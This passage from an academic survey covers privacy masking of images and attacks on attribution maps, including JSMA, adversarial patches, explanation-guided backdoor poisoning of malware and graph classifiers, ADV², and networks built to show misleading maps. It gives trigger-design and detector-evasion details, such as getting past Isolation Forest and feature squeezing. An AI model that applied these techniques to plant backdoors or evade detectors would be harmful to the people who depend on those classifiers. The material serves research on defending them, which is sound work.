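Researchers also continue to develop defences that clean the image before classifying it, now called adversarial purification. Many use diffusion models, image generators trained to remove noise. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested whether keeping the purification method secret protects it. They built attacks using one diffusion-based purifier and tried the images on other purifiers based on filtering, compression or diffusion. With perturbations limited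 to 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, without access to the target purifier. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which the attacker knew, so a defender who also keeps the classifier private may do better than this figure suggests.

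## Removing pixels the classifier does not need to protect privacy

Someone who sends a photograph to an online classifier usually reveals far more than the classifier needs. A service that detects smiles also receives an image of the person's hair, glasses and living room, and it may misuse these details or lose them in a security breach. If the sender knew which pixels the classifier ignores, they could remove those pixels before sending the photograph.

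Cryptographic methods also protect the photograph by letting the service classify an image it cannot read. *Not All Features Are Equal* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2021) reports that these methods make classification between 318 and about 14,000 times slower. The paper's method, Cloak, instead removes the parts of the image the classifier does not need. It raised the time VGG-16 takes to classify a photograph from 14.5 to 14.8 milliseconds.

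### Learning how much noise each position tolerates

Cloak treats every colour value as a separate position, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 positions. It adds random noise r to all of them at once, with its own standard deviation σ_i at each position i. Gradient descent then adjusts these standard deviations while the classifier's weights stay fixed. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2\Big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,r}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x+r),\,y)\big]$$

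Here n is the number of positions and f is the classifier. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct class y falls. The first term rewards noise and the second penalises errors, averaged over the training images and many draws of noise. λ sets the weight of accuracy relative to noise. Each σ_i has an upper limit, because otherwise training could keep lowering the loss by raising a few of them indefinitely.

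A position that ends up with a large σ_i tolerates a lot of noise, so the classifier doesn't need it. Cloak replaces every position whose σ_i reaches a chosen threshold with a constant, and sends the rest with a little noise added. Read literally, the paper's mask formula keeps the high-noise positions instead, but its text and pictures follow the rule given here. The threshold made little difference in the smile detection tests, because training had pushed most standard deviations close to either zero or the upper limit.

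A second round of training finds the constants that replace the removed pixels, choosing those that give the classifier the highest accuracy. For the same number of removed pixels, these learned constants gave better accuracy than the alternatives. The classifier may not have been trained on face images made up mostly of black pixels, which is a drawback of the simpler method of replacing removed pixels with black. The learned constants are also the same for every photograph, so they contain no information about the sender.

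This measures tolerance more directly than a gradient map does. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to one photograph, while Cloak tests large changes to many photographs and changes all the positions together. In the saturation example, where the output falls only once x₁ + x₂ drops below 1, a gradient map suggests that both pixels are free to change. Adding noise lowers the output in about 2% of draws if each pixel's noise has a standard deviation of 0.35, or if one pixel's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other pixel has none. The more noise one pixel gets, the less the other can tolerate, and Cloak's loss accounts for this.

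However, the first term of the loss is only loosely connected to privacy. Mutual information is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For independent normal noise, a standard upper limit on what the noisy image reveals about the original is

$$I(x;\,x+r) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\Big(1+\frac{v_i}{\sigma_i^2}\Big)$$

where v_i is the variance of position i across images. Mireshghallah and colleagues began with a similar limit and simplified it to a reward for the average noise variance. Suppose there are two positions with v_i = 1. Noise variances of 1 and 1 earn the same reward as variances of 1.9 and 0.1, but the limit is 1 bit in the first case and about 2 bits in the second. A good value of the loss therefore doesn't guarantee a low limit on the information revealed.

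### What Cloak removed and what adversaries recovered

On three collections of small images, Cloak reduced the mutual information between the original and the published image by 85.01%, with a 1.42% loss in accuracy. The researchers measured this reduction on images with added noise, not on the final version with constants. They estimated the mutual information separately for each colour channel because their software was inaccurate on larger inputs. The software could not handle CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits.

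An experiment on CelebA tested what an adversary could still learn from images after Cloak removed part of them. The service's task was to detect smiles, while the adversaries tried to infer from the same images whether the person wore glasses or had black hair. On the original photographs, the adversaries' classifiers were 96.4% accurate for glasses and 88.2% accurate for black hair. When Cloak removed 95.6% of the positions, both accuracies fell almost to chance (50%), while smile detection lost only 5.16% accuracy.

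These adversaries had never seen images processed by Cloak. Hooker and colleagues showed that a network can fail on such images even when most of the information remains, so this result is weak evidence about what the images contain. Adversaries who retrained their classifiers on Cloak's images did better, and Cloak had to remove 98.3% of the positions to reduce their accuracy to chance. With that many removed, smile detection was 78.9% accurate, compared with 91.8% on the original photographs. A user should rely on the result for retrained classifiers, since a service that receives millions of these images can easily retrain a classifier on them.

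Mireshghallah and colleagues claim that nobody can infer anything about the removed pixels from the image Cloak sends. This claim is too strong because neighbouring pixels are correlated. If Cloak removes one half of a pair of glasses and sends the other, anyone can guess what the missing half looks like.

Cloak can also work without access to the service's weights. The researchers trained substitute VGG-16 networks, used them to learn the noise levels, and sent the resulting images to a service that used ResNet-18. With 33% of the positions removed, the service detected smiles with 91.3% accuracy, close to its usual 91.8%. Carter and colleagues' sufficient subsets transferred much less well between networks, but each subset kept only 5% of the pixels and was chosen for a single image.

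### Averages and individuals

Mutual information is an average over everyone who uses the service, so it can be low even if a few people lose all their privacy. Suppose one photograph in a thousand shows a badge with one of about a million possible numbers, and the number stays readable. That person has revealed 20 bits, but the average over all users is about 0.03 bits. An 85% reduction in mutual information therefore doesn't guarantee any individual's privacy.

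It also doesn't show which information is left. In *TrustCLIP*, Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026) argue that the two kinds of evidence used for Cloak, mutual information estimates and tests with attribute classifiers, both miss a newer threat. Image generators can now rebuild a realistic picture from what a service receives, including details that no attribute classifier tested for.

### One mask for every photograph

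Cloak uses the same mask for every photograph in a task, which works only if the relevant parts are always in about the same place. In a set of centred portraits, the mask for smile detection can keep the area around the mouth. If someone stands further to the left, the same mask may keep their ear and remove their mouth.

Cloak's results on CIFAR-100, where objects vary in position, fit this concern. Losing information reduced accuracy more there than it did for handwritten digits or faces. Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, which was 20 in the CIFAR-100 task and two in the others. Object position and the number of classes may both contribute, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

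The obvious solution, choosing a new mask for each photograph, can reveal something about the photograph because the mask depends on it. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) measured this leak in a related system, where the phone runs the first layers of a network and, to save bandwidth, sends a server only the largest 5% of the resulting values, along with their positions.

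The researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct faces from the positions alone. A face recognition program matched 24.5% of the reconstructions to the right person among 211, compared with 0.47% by chance. With both positions and values, it matched 24.9%. For people the decoder had not been trained on, the match rate from positions alone was 20.8%. When the researchers kept the values but moved them to random positions, the match rate fell to 1.1%.

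These figures are for positions in a network's internal layers and may differ for pixels. But the outline of the pixels a phone sends could reveal a person's pose or the shape of their face, much as a published attribution map can leak private data. A fixed mask avoids this leak, although the values sent through it still reveal information. The designer of such a system therefore has to choose between a fixed mask, which requires aligned images, and a mask for each image, which is itself private data.

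### When the task needs private pixels

Even a perfect mask keeps the pixels that the task requires, and these may be private, such as the name on a badge that a service has to read. A more common problem is that a region contains both what the task needs and something it doesn't, such as a jacket with a badge on it.

*Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs* (Zaree, Katevas and colleagues, 2026) describes QGVM, a program that hides parts of an image before it goes to an online model that answers questions about images. QGVM runs on the user's side and doesn't consult the online model. One detector finds the region that the question refers to, and others list the faces, licence plates, text and similar items anywhere in the image. A small language model uses the question to identify which kinds of item the answer requires. QGVM blacks out the other items and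 usually the background. For example, it hides a person's name badge when the user asks about the colour of their jacket, but leaves the badge visible when the user asks for their name.

The table compares QGVM with cropping the image to the relevant region. The tests used questions about 65 photographs, and the leakage figures cover faces and text that weren't needed to answer them.

| Image sent | Correct answers (GPT-6.1 Sol) | Faces re-identified | Private text recovered |
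|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 86.7% | 98.9% | 80.2% |
| Relevant region only | 86.1% | 57.4% | 45.8% |
| QGVM | 86.5% | 4.5% | 23.3% |

Cropping left more than half of the faces identifiable, so finding the region that matters to the task is not enough to protect privacy. An attribution map has the same limitation, because a high score on the jacket doesn't show whether the classifier needs the badge.

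QGVM did less well on images the researchers had set aside for testing. Recovery of unneeded private text fell from 74.9% with cropping to 15.3% with QGVM, but the share of answers that kept their key information also fell, from 82.4% to 56.7%. Location was also hard to hide. On another set of photographs, Claude Opus 5.5 placed 58.3% of the originals within 25 kilometres of the correct location, and still placed 34.2% after QGVM. Zaree and colleagues don't claim any formal guarantee.

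QGVM took a median of 1.11 seconds per image on a graphics processor. A small question-answering model took 0.75 seconds on the same processor but needed almost six times as much memory. A user whose device can run such a model may prefer to run it locally and send no data.

The information a task needs can compromise privacy even when it contains no pictures. In *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, Xu and Ayday (2026) tested maps that a household robot might send to an outside navigation service. The robot navigated simulated homes equally well with each of three formats, but an attacker could match a map to the right home in 53.2% to 97.0% of cases, depending on the format. The most abstract format was not the safest in the main test, so removing detail doesn't necessarily improve privacy.

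### Resistance to reconstruction

How the sender hides pixels also affects privacy. *Privacy Blur* (2025) reports that attackers were quite successful at reversing Gaussian blur, although less so as the blur got stronger. Blurring the low-attribution pixels may therefore leave much of their content recoverable. If the sender replaces them with a constant value instead, an attacker can only infer their content from the surrounding pixels.

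Some researchers train a network to transform the whole image so that attackers can't reconstruct it. In *Privacy Aware Offloading of Deep Neural Networks*, Leroux, Verbelen and colleagues (2018) trained two networks against each other, one to obscure the image while keeping it recognisable to a fixed classifier, and the other to recover the original. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points, and the recovered pictures showed little more than the background colour and the object's location. The experiment showed only that one network failed to recover the originals, although Leroux and colleagues concluded that recovery is impossible. Mireshghallah and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation too weak to be irreversible.

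The transformation also depended heavily on the classifier. When Leroux and colleagues trained the obscuring network with one ResNet-18 and tested it on another that differed only in its random starting weights, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 53.8%. The sender would therefore have to retrain the obscuring network whenever the service updated its classifier.

TrustCLIP has a more demanding test. It protects the lists of numbers that CLIP, a network many systems use to interpret images, produces. A small added network learns to alter these numbers so that other programs can still use them but an image generator reconstructs the photograph badly. Athanasiou and colleagues then trained a new generator on the altered numbers, to simulate an attacker who adapts to the protection. The reconstructions were about 2.5 times further from the originals on a measure of visual similarity, and classification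 accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the unprotected system. This is better evidence than a test against the original generator alone, although a different attack might still recover more.

*FedPix* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to training. Users' devices shrink and alter their images before sending them to a server, which trains a classifier on the altered images and improves the program that alters them. The classifier reached 65.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.98% for a standard method in which the devices share updates to the network. The method does not protect the labels, which the server sees unaltered.

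Their evidence of privacy is partly a low peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares a reconstruction with the original pixel by pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared error. The lowest figure they report for an attacker's reconstructions is 6.87 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.45. If an image's pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a plain grey rectangle scores 10.8, so the attack did worse than a blind guess would on such an image. This may mean that the attack was weak, and it doesn't show that the information is gone. A photographic negative can also have a very low PSNR, yet anyone can turn it back into the original.

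*Only Whats Necessary* (2026) reduces the information in video under several settings and tests each result with two programs, one that detects unusual events and one that infers private information. An operator can then compare the trade-off between detection and privacy at each setting, but the privacy score is only as reliable as the program that infers private information.

### Hiding data in pixels a network ignores

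Pixels that a network doesn't need can also carry a hidden message. Steganography conceals data inside an ordinary file, for example by changing the colour values of a photograph by 1. These changes are too small to see but can still affect a classifier. *BASN* (Yang, 2019) shows a picture of a goldfish that ResNet-18 labeled "proboscis monkey" after a standard method hid data in it. A wrong label like this could draw attention to the image.

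Yang trained two networks that each produce a map of how much change every pixel can take. One identifies complex textures, where people are unlikely to notice a difference. The other identifies where changes least affect ResNet-18's feature maps. The sender combines the two maps either by taking the lower value at each pixel, which is safer, or by averaging them, which leaves room for more data.

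The receiver has only the altered photograph, so they must recompute the maps from it to find the data. Training therefore also penalises any difference between the maps before and after the message is added. The match is not perfect, so some bits are lost. With the lower of the two values, one version stored 1.29 bits per pixel with an error rate of 1.06%. That would be about 8 kilobytes in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. One version with averaged maps stored 3.89 bits per pixel with an error rate of 2.22%.

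ResNet-18's feature maps changed by only about 2% on average, even for most images with more than 3 bits per pixel. Yang measured this on the network used in training, so another classifier's feature maps might change more.

Keeping a classifier's output stable doesn't hide the message from programs built to find it. One public detection tool did little better than guessing, but a detector trained on examples of Yang's images worked quite well on those that carried more data. Yang proposes keeping the images private so that nobody can train such a detector. This would not stop an attacker who obtained the embedding program and used it to make new examples.

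## How attackers use attribution maps

An attacker who knows a classifier's weights can compute the same attribution maps as its owner. In *SoK*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) sorted 75 studies of explanation methods in computer security into four categories by purpose, one of which was offensive use. Attackers use the maps to cause wrong predictions, plant backdoors and recover secrets about a model or its data. They can also manipulate the maps, which particularly endangers any defence that uses a map to choose pixels.

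### Changing the pixels that matter most

The most direct attack alters the pixels with the highest scores, whereas defenders alter those with the lowest. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). The attacker chooses a wrong label t in advance and needs the network's architecture and weights, but not its training data.

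An ordinary saliency map covers one class, but this attacker wants to raise the score of t and lower the others. The attack therefore combines the derivatives of all the network's outputs. If the outputs are class scores, the value of pixel i in the adversarial map is

$$A_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial S_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j\ne t}\dfrac{\partial S_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial S_t}{\partial x_i}\,\Big|\displaystyle\sum_{j\ne t}\dfrac{\partial S_j}{\partial x_i}\Big| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

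A pixel scores highly if brightening it raises the target class's score and lowers the sum of the other classes' scores. If the map used probabilities instead of class scores, the second factor would add nothing, because probabilities always sum to 1. The map would just be the square of the target's derivative wherever that derivative is positive.

Few pixels meet both conditions on their own, so Papernot and colleagues searched for pairs. In their example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes together, and another has −0.5 and −6. Each scores zero alone, the first because increasing it also raises the other classes' combined output and the second because increasing it lowers the target's output. Their derivatives add up to 4.5 and −5.9, so an attacker who changes both pixels has a strong pair.

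In 97.10% of attempts, the attack made LeNet label a handwritten digit from MNIST as a chosen wrong digit. It changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784, and took less than a second per image. The attack is much harder to run on larger images. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, lists the computation needed for ImageNet photographs as an important limitation. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 11 billion pairs of colour values.

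The changes are also easy to see, according to *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images* (2020). Its attack uses Grad-CAM to decide where to put a patch of less visible changes.

An attacker can sometimes change a classifier's output through a pixel with a low derivative. Papernot and colleagues trained a tiny network with two inputs to output 1 only if both inputs round to 1. When the second input is close to 0, the derivative is small, and they advise attackers to look elsewhere. That advice is good for small changes, but with the first input at 1, the output rises from 0.11 to 0.95 as the second rises from 0.37 to 0.43. An attacker who can raise the second input from 0 to 0.43 therefore changes the answer, even though that input would rank as unimportant on a saliency map computed at the starting point.

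### A patch outside the object

In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) gave the attacker this freedom over a small area. They placed a 42-by-42-pixel patch, about 2% of the image, in a corner where it would not cover the main object. They had white-box access to the classifier, Inception v3.

They trained a patch for each of 14 wrong labels, using 100 photographs and random positions, then placed it in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. When the patch was limited to ordinary pixel values, the chosen label ranked first in 74.1% of cases and had a probability of at least 90% in 28.3%. When the values could go beyond the range of a real image, the chosen label ranked first in 89% of cases. Results also varied greatly by label. The ordinary-value patch for "baseball" worked on most kinds of photograph, while the one for "volcano" rarely worked.

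Karmon and colleagues did not check whether the classifier ignored the corners of the clean photographs, but an earlier experiment of theirs provides indirect evidence that it often did. They made each patch for one photograph and one exact position, and when they moved it by a single pixel, the classifier went back to the original label with high confidence. The moved patch still covered nearly all of the same corner with strong noise, so the classifier evidently did not need the original content there to assign that label.

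The corner therefore had little effect on the classification with one pattern in it, but determined the classification when almost the same pattern was placed one pixel away. An attacker can use the gradient to find the pattern that works, but a defender who tests the corner with random noise will practically never produce the fur, eyes and other features that Karmon and colleagues saw in their patches.

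A corner can have so much influence because a CNN applies the same filters everywhere, and Inception v3 averages its last feature maps, which gives every position equal weight. A pattern that suggests "baseball" at the centre therefore also suggests it in a corner. Suppose the last grid has 64 cells and an elephant fills 20 of them, each contributing 8 to "elephant" before averaging. The class score is 160/64 = 2.5. The corner cells contribute nothing, and a class activation map correctly shows them as zero. If a patch makes four of them contribute 50 each to "baseball", that class scores 200/64, or about 3.1, and the network predicts "baseball".

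In a test by Karmon and colleagues, maps of attacked images rarely revealed the patch. They computed the gradient changes needed to restore the original label or remove the wrong one, then found the most active window of the patch's size. This window overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases, and in less than 1% in most versions of the test. A window placed at random would overlap it in about 2.7%. An ordinary saliency map might do better, because these maps add up gradients over several steps. The test also included some images on which the patch had failed.

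Hayes, by contrast, found dense clusters of high scores on his patches, while for most of the 2025 IAP patches, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map was outside the patch. Whether a map exposes a patch therefore seems to depend on both the map and the patch.

### Backdoors in important and unimportant places

An attacker who can influence the training data can plant a backdoor, so that a chosen pattern, the trigger, later produces a chosen label. Two of the main studies that used explanations to design triggers worked with malware and graphs instead of photographs, but they also address which inputs to alter.

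In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) attacked classifiers that detect Windows malware from 2,351 numerical features. Security companies train such classifiers partly on files submitted by outsiders, so an attacker can submit harmless programs that carry the trigger. These programs are correctly labeled, but the classifier learns to treat the trigger as a sign of a harmless program and later misses malware that carries it.

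The attackers used SHAP scores to choose both the features in the trigger and their values. For the most effective triggers, they chose the features with the largest total absolute scores, because these have the most influence on the classifier. They then chose values that were rare or had scores close to zero, which did not push the classifier strongly toward any class. Severi and colleagues did not report triggers on the least important features, so we cannot tell from their results whether those would have worked.

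In the least restricted version, the attackers could alter any feature and supplied 1% of the training files. After the strongest attack with a trigger of eight features, a decision-tree classifier caught less than 3% of the triggered malware it had previously recognised. The classifier's accuracy on other files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. In a more restricted version, the attackers could query the classifier but not see inside it, and could alter only 17 features that are practical to change in a real program. The classifier then caught 44.62% of the triggered malware.

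The best countermeasure also relied on feature importance. Severi and colleagues ran Isolation Forest, which detects unusual data points, on the 32 most important features. It found all 6,000 poisoned files from the attacks that used rare or low-scoring values, but it also discarded between 11,000 and 15,000 of the 300,000 harmless training files. It found only about 1% of the poisoned files when it ran on all the features. Another filter, based on clustering, discarded between 31% and 46% of the harmless files and still missed many poisoned ones.

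A different kind of trigger, built from values that occur together in real harmless files, mostly evaded Isolation Forest, which found 204 of the 6,000. But the attack was weak under the same restrictions, since the decision-tree classifier still caught 83% of the triggered malware.

That trade-off now looks less favourable to the defender. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing the values of a trigger's features while keeping the features themselves fixed. The table shows results for attacks that poisoned 1% of the training files and put the trigger in harmless files that resembled malware.

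| Values in the trigger | Attack success without filtering | Poisoned files found by Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 97.94% | 100.00% |
| Frequent values with low SHAP scores | 98.87% | 99.71% |
| Values at the 95th percentile | 93.74% | 6.33% |
| Values that occur together in harmless files | 86.86% | 0.00% |

Much of this success depends on which files carry the trigger. When Utomo and colleagues put the trigger in randomly chosen harmless files, the two stealthier attacks in the table succeeded about 46% of the time. On a newer collection from 2024, rare values succeeded 15.74% of the time with random files and 99.14% with malware-like ones. These figures are averages of three runs. The experiments changed only the lists of features, so they do not show that the triggers would work in real programs.

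In *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) tested low-importance positions directly. They attacked graph neural networks, which classify structures made of nodes and connections, such as molecules. They used an explanation program, GNNExplainer, to rank the nodes of each graph by importance. They then put the trigger, a fixed pattern of connections, on the most important nodes, the least important ones or random ones. They could retrain the network and, unlike Severi and colleagues, change the labels of the poisoned examples.

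On one type of network, all three trigger placements succeeded more than 93% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean graphs by less than 4%. Triggers on the least important nodes worked about as well as triggers on random nodes and better than triggers on the most important ones, except in one combination of network and dataset. Xu and colleagues suggest that a trigger on the most important nodes destroys the evidence for the original class, so the network has to use capacity to tell the classes apart and has less left for learning the trigger. They also argue that a trigger on unimportant nodes is harder to detect.

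Later papers differ in which node features they use. *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* (2023) compares a node's most and least important features, and *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses the most important ones.

For a defender, the result on unimportant nodes is the more worrying one. A map of the original network describes what that network uses, and training on poisoned data can make a position important that was not important before. Computing a new map may not help either. Suppose v is the brightness of a corner pixel, between 0 and 1, and the backdoored network adds this term to the attacker's chosen class:

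$$50\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v - 0.9)$$

In any photograph where v is below 0.9, the term and its gradient are both zero. The pixel looks unimportant, and noise that keeps v below 0.9 doesn't change the label. But setting v to 1 adds 5 to the class score. To discover the backdoor, the defender has to try a replacement that contains the trigger or examine an image that already contains it.

### Secrets in the map

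A service may publish attribution maps to explain its predictions. Nadeem and colleagues list three privacy attacks that explanations can assist: model extraction, membership inference and model inversion. How much a map reveals depends on how the service computes it.

For extraction, the plain gradient is especially revealing. Consider a classifier whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

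$$S(x) = w\cdot x + b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla_x S = w$$

A gradient map that keeps its signs and all three colour channels contains every weight, and one class score then gives the bias b. An attacker who sees only scores needs one query per unknown, as in the equation-solving attacks described earlier. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, that means 150,529 queries, compared with one query that also returns the map.

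Networks with hidden layers take more than one map, but each map still supplies many numbers at once. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is the sum of the contributions from the ReLUs that are switched on. Take

$$S = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 5)$$

At (0, 0), only the second unit is on, and the gradient is (1, −1). At (1, 1), both units are on, and the gradient is (4, 5). The difference, (3, 6), gives the first unit's weights, 1 and 2, up to a constant factor. With ordinary queries, an attacker has to repeat the measurement in different directions to get the same information. Even with gradients, the attacker has to find two images between which only one unit switches.

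An owner can reduce this leak by publishing less, but honest users then get a less informative explanation. The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues already discards the signs and two of the three colour channels, and a Grad-CAM map of VGG-16 contains only 196 separate values. At the extreme, a map that stays the same whatever the weights are gives an attacker no help with extraction, but it explains nothing about the trained network. Guided Backpropagation came close to producing such a map in the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues.

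Membership inference asks whether a particular example was in the training data, which can itself be sensitive if the data are, say, the records of patients with one disease. Networks that have partly memorised their training data tend to be more confident on those examples. A gradient map can reveal this confidence even if the service returns only a label. In a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient of the probability P is

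$$\nabla_x P = P(1-P)\,w$$

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.21 when P is 0.7 and about 0.01 when P is 0.99, so the map's values are about 21 times smaller for the more confident prediction. Rescaling every map to the same maximum removes this clue to the model's confidence but makes the maps harder to compare. A map of the class score does not contain the clue, because its gradient is always w. If the service already returns probabilities, the probability map adds nothing for the attacker. Deeper networks may leak information in less obvious ways.

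In model inversion, an attacker tries to recover an input, or typical inputs of a class, from what the model returns. For a linear classifier with weights w, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives each pixel value x_i the score w_i x_i. An attacker who knows the weights can divide each score by its weight to recover the pixel value, except where the weight is zero. The plain gradient of the same classifier is w for every photograph, so an attacker learns nothing about a particular photograph from it.

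Nie and colleagues showed that Guided Backpropagation partly recovers the image, so an organisation that withheld a photograph but published this map might reveal the outlines of what it was trying to hide. Adebayo and colleagues' map of a child's hand is an example. A sender who removes private pixels from a photograph but publishes a map computed on the original runs the same risk.

### Fooling the classifier and the map together

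Some defenders check attribution maps for signs of an attack. If an adversarial example makes a network label an elephant "mug", the map often looks odd, and a person may notice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, designed an attack that produces both a wrong label and a convincing map. Their attacker knows the classifier's weights and how the map is made.

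The attack, ADV², adds a term for the map to the usual search for an adversarial example:

$$\min_{x'} \; L\big(f(x'), t\big) + \lambda\,\big\|g(x') - m_t\big\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here g(x′) is the map of the altered image and m_t is the map the attacker wants, such as the clean photograph's map. L measures how far the classifier is from giving the wrong label t, λ sets the relative weight of the two aims, and ε limits the change to each pixel.

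Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-169, each on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They used four kinds of map: the plain gradient, CAM, the mask-producing network of Dabkowski and Gal, and the masks of *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. The attack produced the chosen wrong label in 96% to 100% of cases, almost as often as an ordinary PGD attack. The average difference between its maps and those of the clean images was more than 60% smaller than with PGD. The attack gave similar results on a classifier for skin lesions, where a doctor might rely on the map to check the diagnosis.

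They then chose target maps unrelated to the photograph, with high scores only inside a random rectangle or circle. The ResNet still gave the wrong label in 99% to 100% of cases. The table gives the average difference per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the map of the attacked image and each of two other maps.

| Kind of map | Difference from the attacker's chosen map | Difference from the clean photograph's map |
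|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| CAM | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Mask found by a search for each image | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Mask produced by a trained network | 0.07 | 0.49 |

CAM maps were the easiest to control and plain gradient maps the hardest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack needs the gradient to change the label, which makes it hard to also keep the gradient map as the attacker wants it. They also prove that, for Integrated Gradients in a two-class classifier with the clean image as the baseline, the rise in the probability of the wrong class cannot exceed the total absolute change in the attribution scores.

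This limit gives a defender little protection. Raising a probability by 0.9 requires a total change of at least 0.9 in the scores, but the attacker can spread that over 150,528 colour values. The average change is then about 0.000006 per value, which is too small to see. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may be too loose to prevent an attack.

One explanation for the attack's success is that each attribution method describes only one aspect of the network's behaviour, so attackers can produce the map they want while changing other aspects of that behaviour.

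### Networks built to show misleading maps

Someone who trains a network and then supplies it to others controls its weights, so they can add a term for the map to the training loss, much as ADV² adds one to its search for an adversarial image. The resulting network can classify images normally while producing misleading maps.

A small example shows why good accuracy does not rule this out. Suppose a corner pixel x_b is black, with a value of 0, in every image of a dataset, as is typical of handwritten digits on an empty background. Let S be an honest class score whose gradient never exceeds 5, and let the supplier replace it with

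$$S'(x) = S(x) + 100\,x_b$$

The two scores are equal on every image in the dataset. But in the gradient map of S′, the corner has a value of about 100 and everything else has a value of 5 or less. When the map is rescaled for display, the digit almost disappears. A defender who selected pixels below a quarter of the maximum, as Guiga and Roscoe did, would select every pixel except the corner, including the whole digit.

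The map correctly shows that slightly brightening the corner raises S′, but it is misleading about how the network classifies real digits. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would give the corner a score of zero and show the digit again. Rerunning the network with the corner painted white would also expose the extra term. A more careful supplier could try to fool several methods at once, so agreement between two maps is only limited reassurance about a network from an untrusted source.

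### Defences that choose pixels by map

An attacker who can control the map can also influence which pixels a map-based defence alters. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest this risk, although they did not attack these defences.

Pixel deflection, for example, mostly leaves pixels unchanged if they have high scores in class activation maps, the kind of map that was easiest to manipulate. An attacker could raise the scores where the adversarial changes matter most and lower them on the object, so that the defence damages the evidence for the correct label instead of the adversarial changes. Pixel deflection averages the maps over five classes, which might make this attack harder, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

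An attacker could also exploit Hayes's defence, which blacks out dense clusters of high scores, by moving the cluster from the patch to the object so that the defence removes the object. Against Guiga and Roscoe's defence, the attacker would prefer a map that selects few pixels or pixels with little effect. That attacker does not know the last layer and would have to estimate it, so the attack might be less precise than ADV².

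Testing the chosen pixels on the classifier does not solve the problem, because the test compares the label before and after those pixels change. If the image is already an adversarial example, an unchanged label may just be the same wrong label.

Zhang and colleagues propose using several kinds of map together, because an image made to fool one usually failed to fool the others. On the ResNet, images designed to preserve the plain gradient map changed the CAM by an average of 0.24, about as much as ordinary PGD images did (0.22). The defender has to compute more maps for every image and decide what to do when they disagree, as they often do even on clean images. An adaptive attacker could also include all the maps in the search.

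That last concern is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues adapted their attack to another detector, feature squeezing, in the same study. Feature squeezing compares the network's predictions for an image and a simplified copy. With one kind of smoothing, it detected about 99% of the original ADV² images in two versions of the attack. After they added the detector to the attack's objective, feature squeezing detected 16.5% of the images in one version and 3.4% in the other.

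They also propose including the attack when training the map. They retrained the mask-producing network so that its masks would change when an attack changed the classifier's behaviour. The retrained network produced clearly different maps for clean and attacked images, and its maps for clean images changed little from before. This method requires running the attack throughout training, and it works only for maps produced by a separately trained network. A gradient map or a CAM is computed directly from the classifier's weights, so the defender would have to retrain the classifier.

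A defender can also use one mask for every image. Cloak learns such a mask in advance, so an attacker cannot change it by altering a photograph, although poisoned training data might. However, a fixed mask suits only aligned images. Pixel deflection could instead choose pixels at random, which would leave no map to manipulate. This would affect its results little, since the map contributed little to them. Pixel deflection would probably still fail against the attack by Athalye and Carlini, which did not depend on a false map.

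## Who should have access to interpretability tools

Most attacks that use attribution maps require more than knowing how to compute one. ADV², for example, requires the network's weights, and extracting a model from gradient maps requires a service that provides them. Access therefore depends on three separate decisions, which are whether researchers publish a method such as Grad-CAM, whether a network's owner publishes its weights, and whether a service's operator explains each prediction to the user.

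### Method, weights and explanation

| What is released | What defenders gain | What attackers gain | Is withholding feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method | Other researchers can test it and find its faults | Instructions, which give exact maps only with the weights | Only before first publication |
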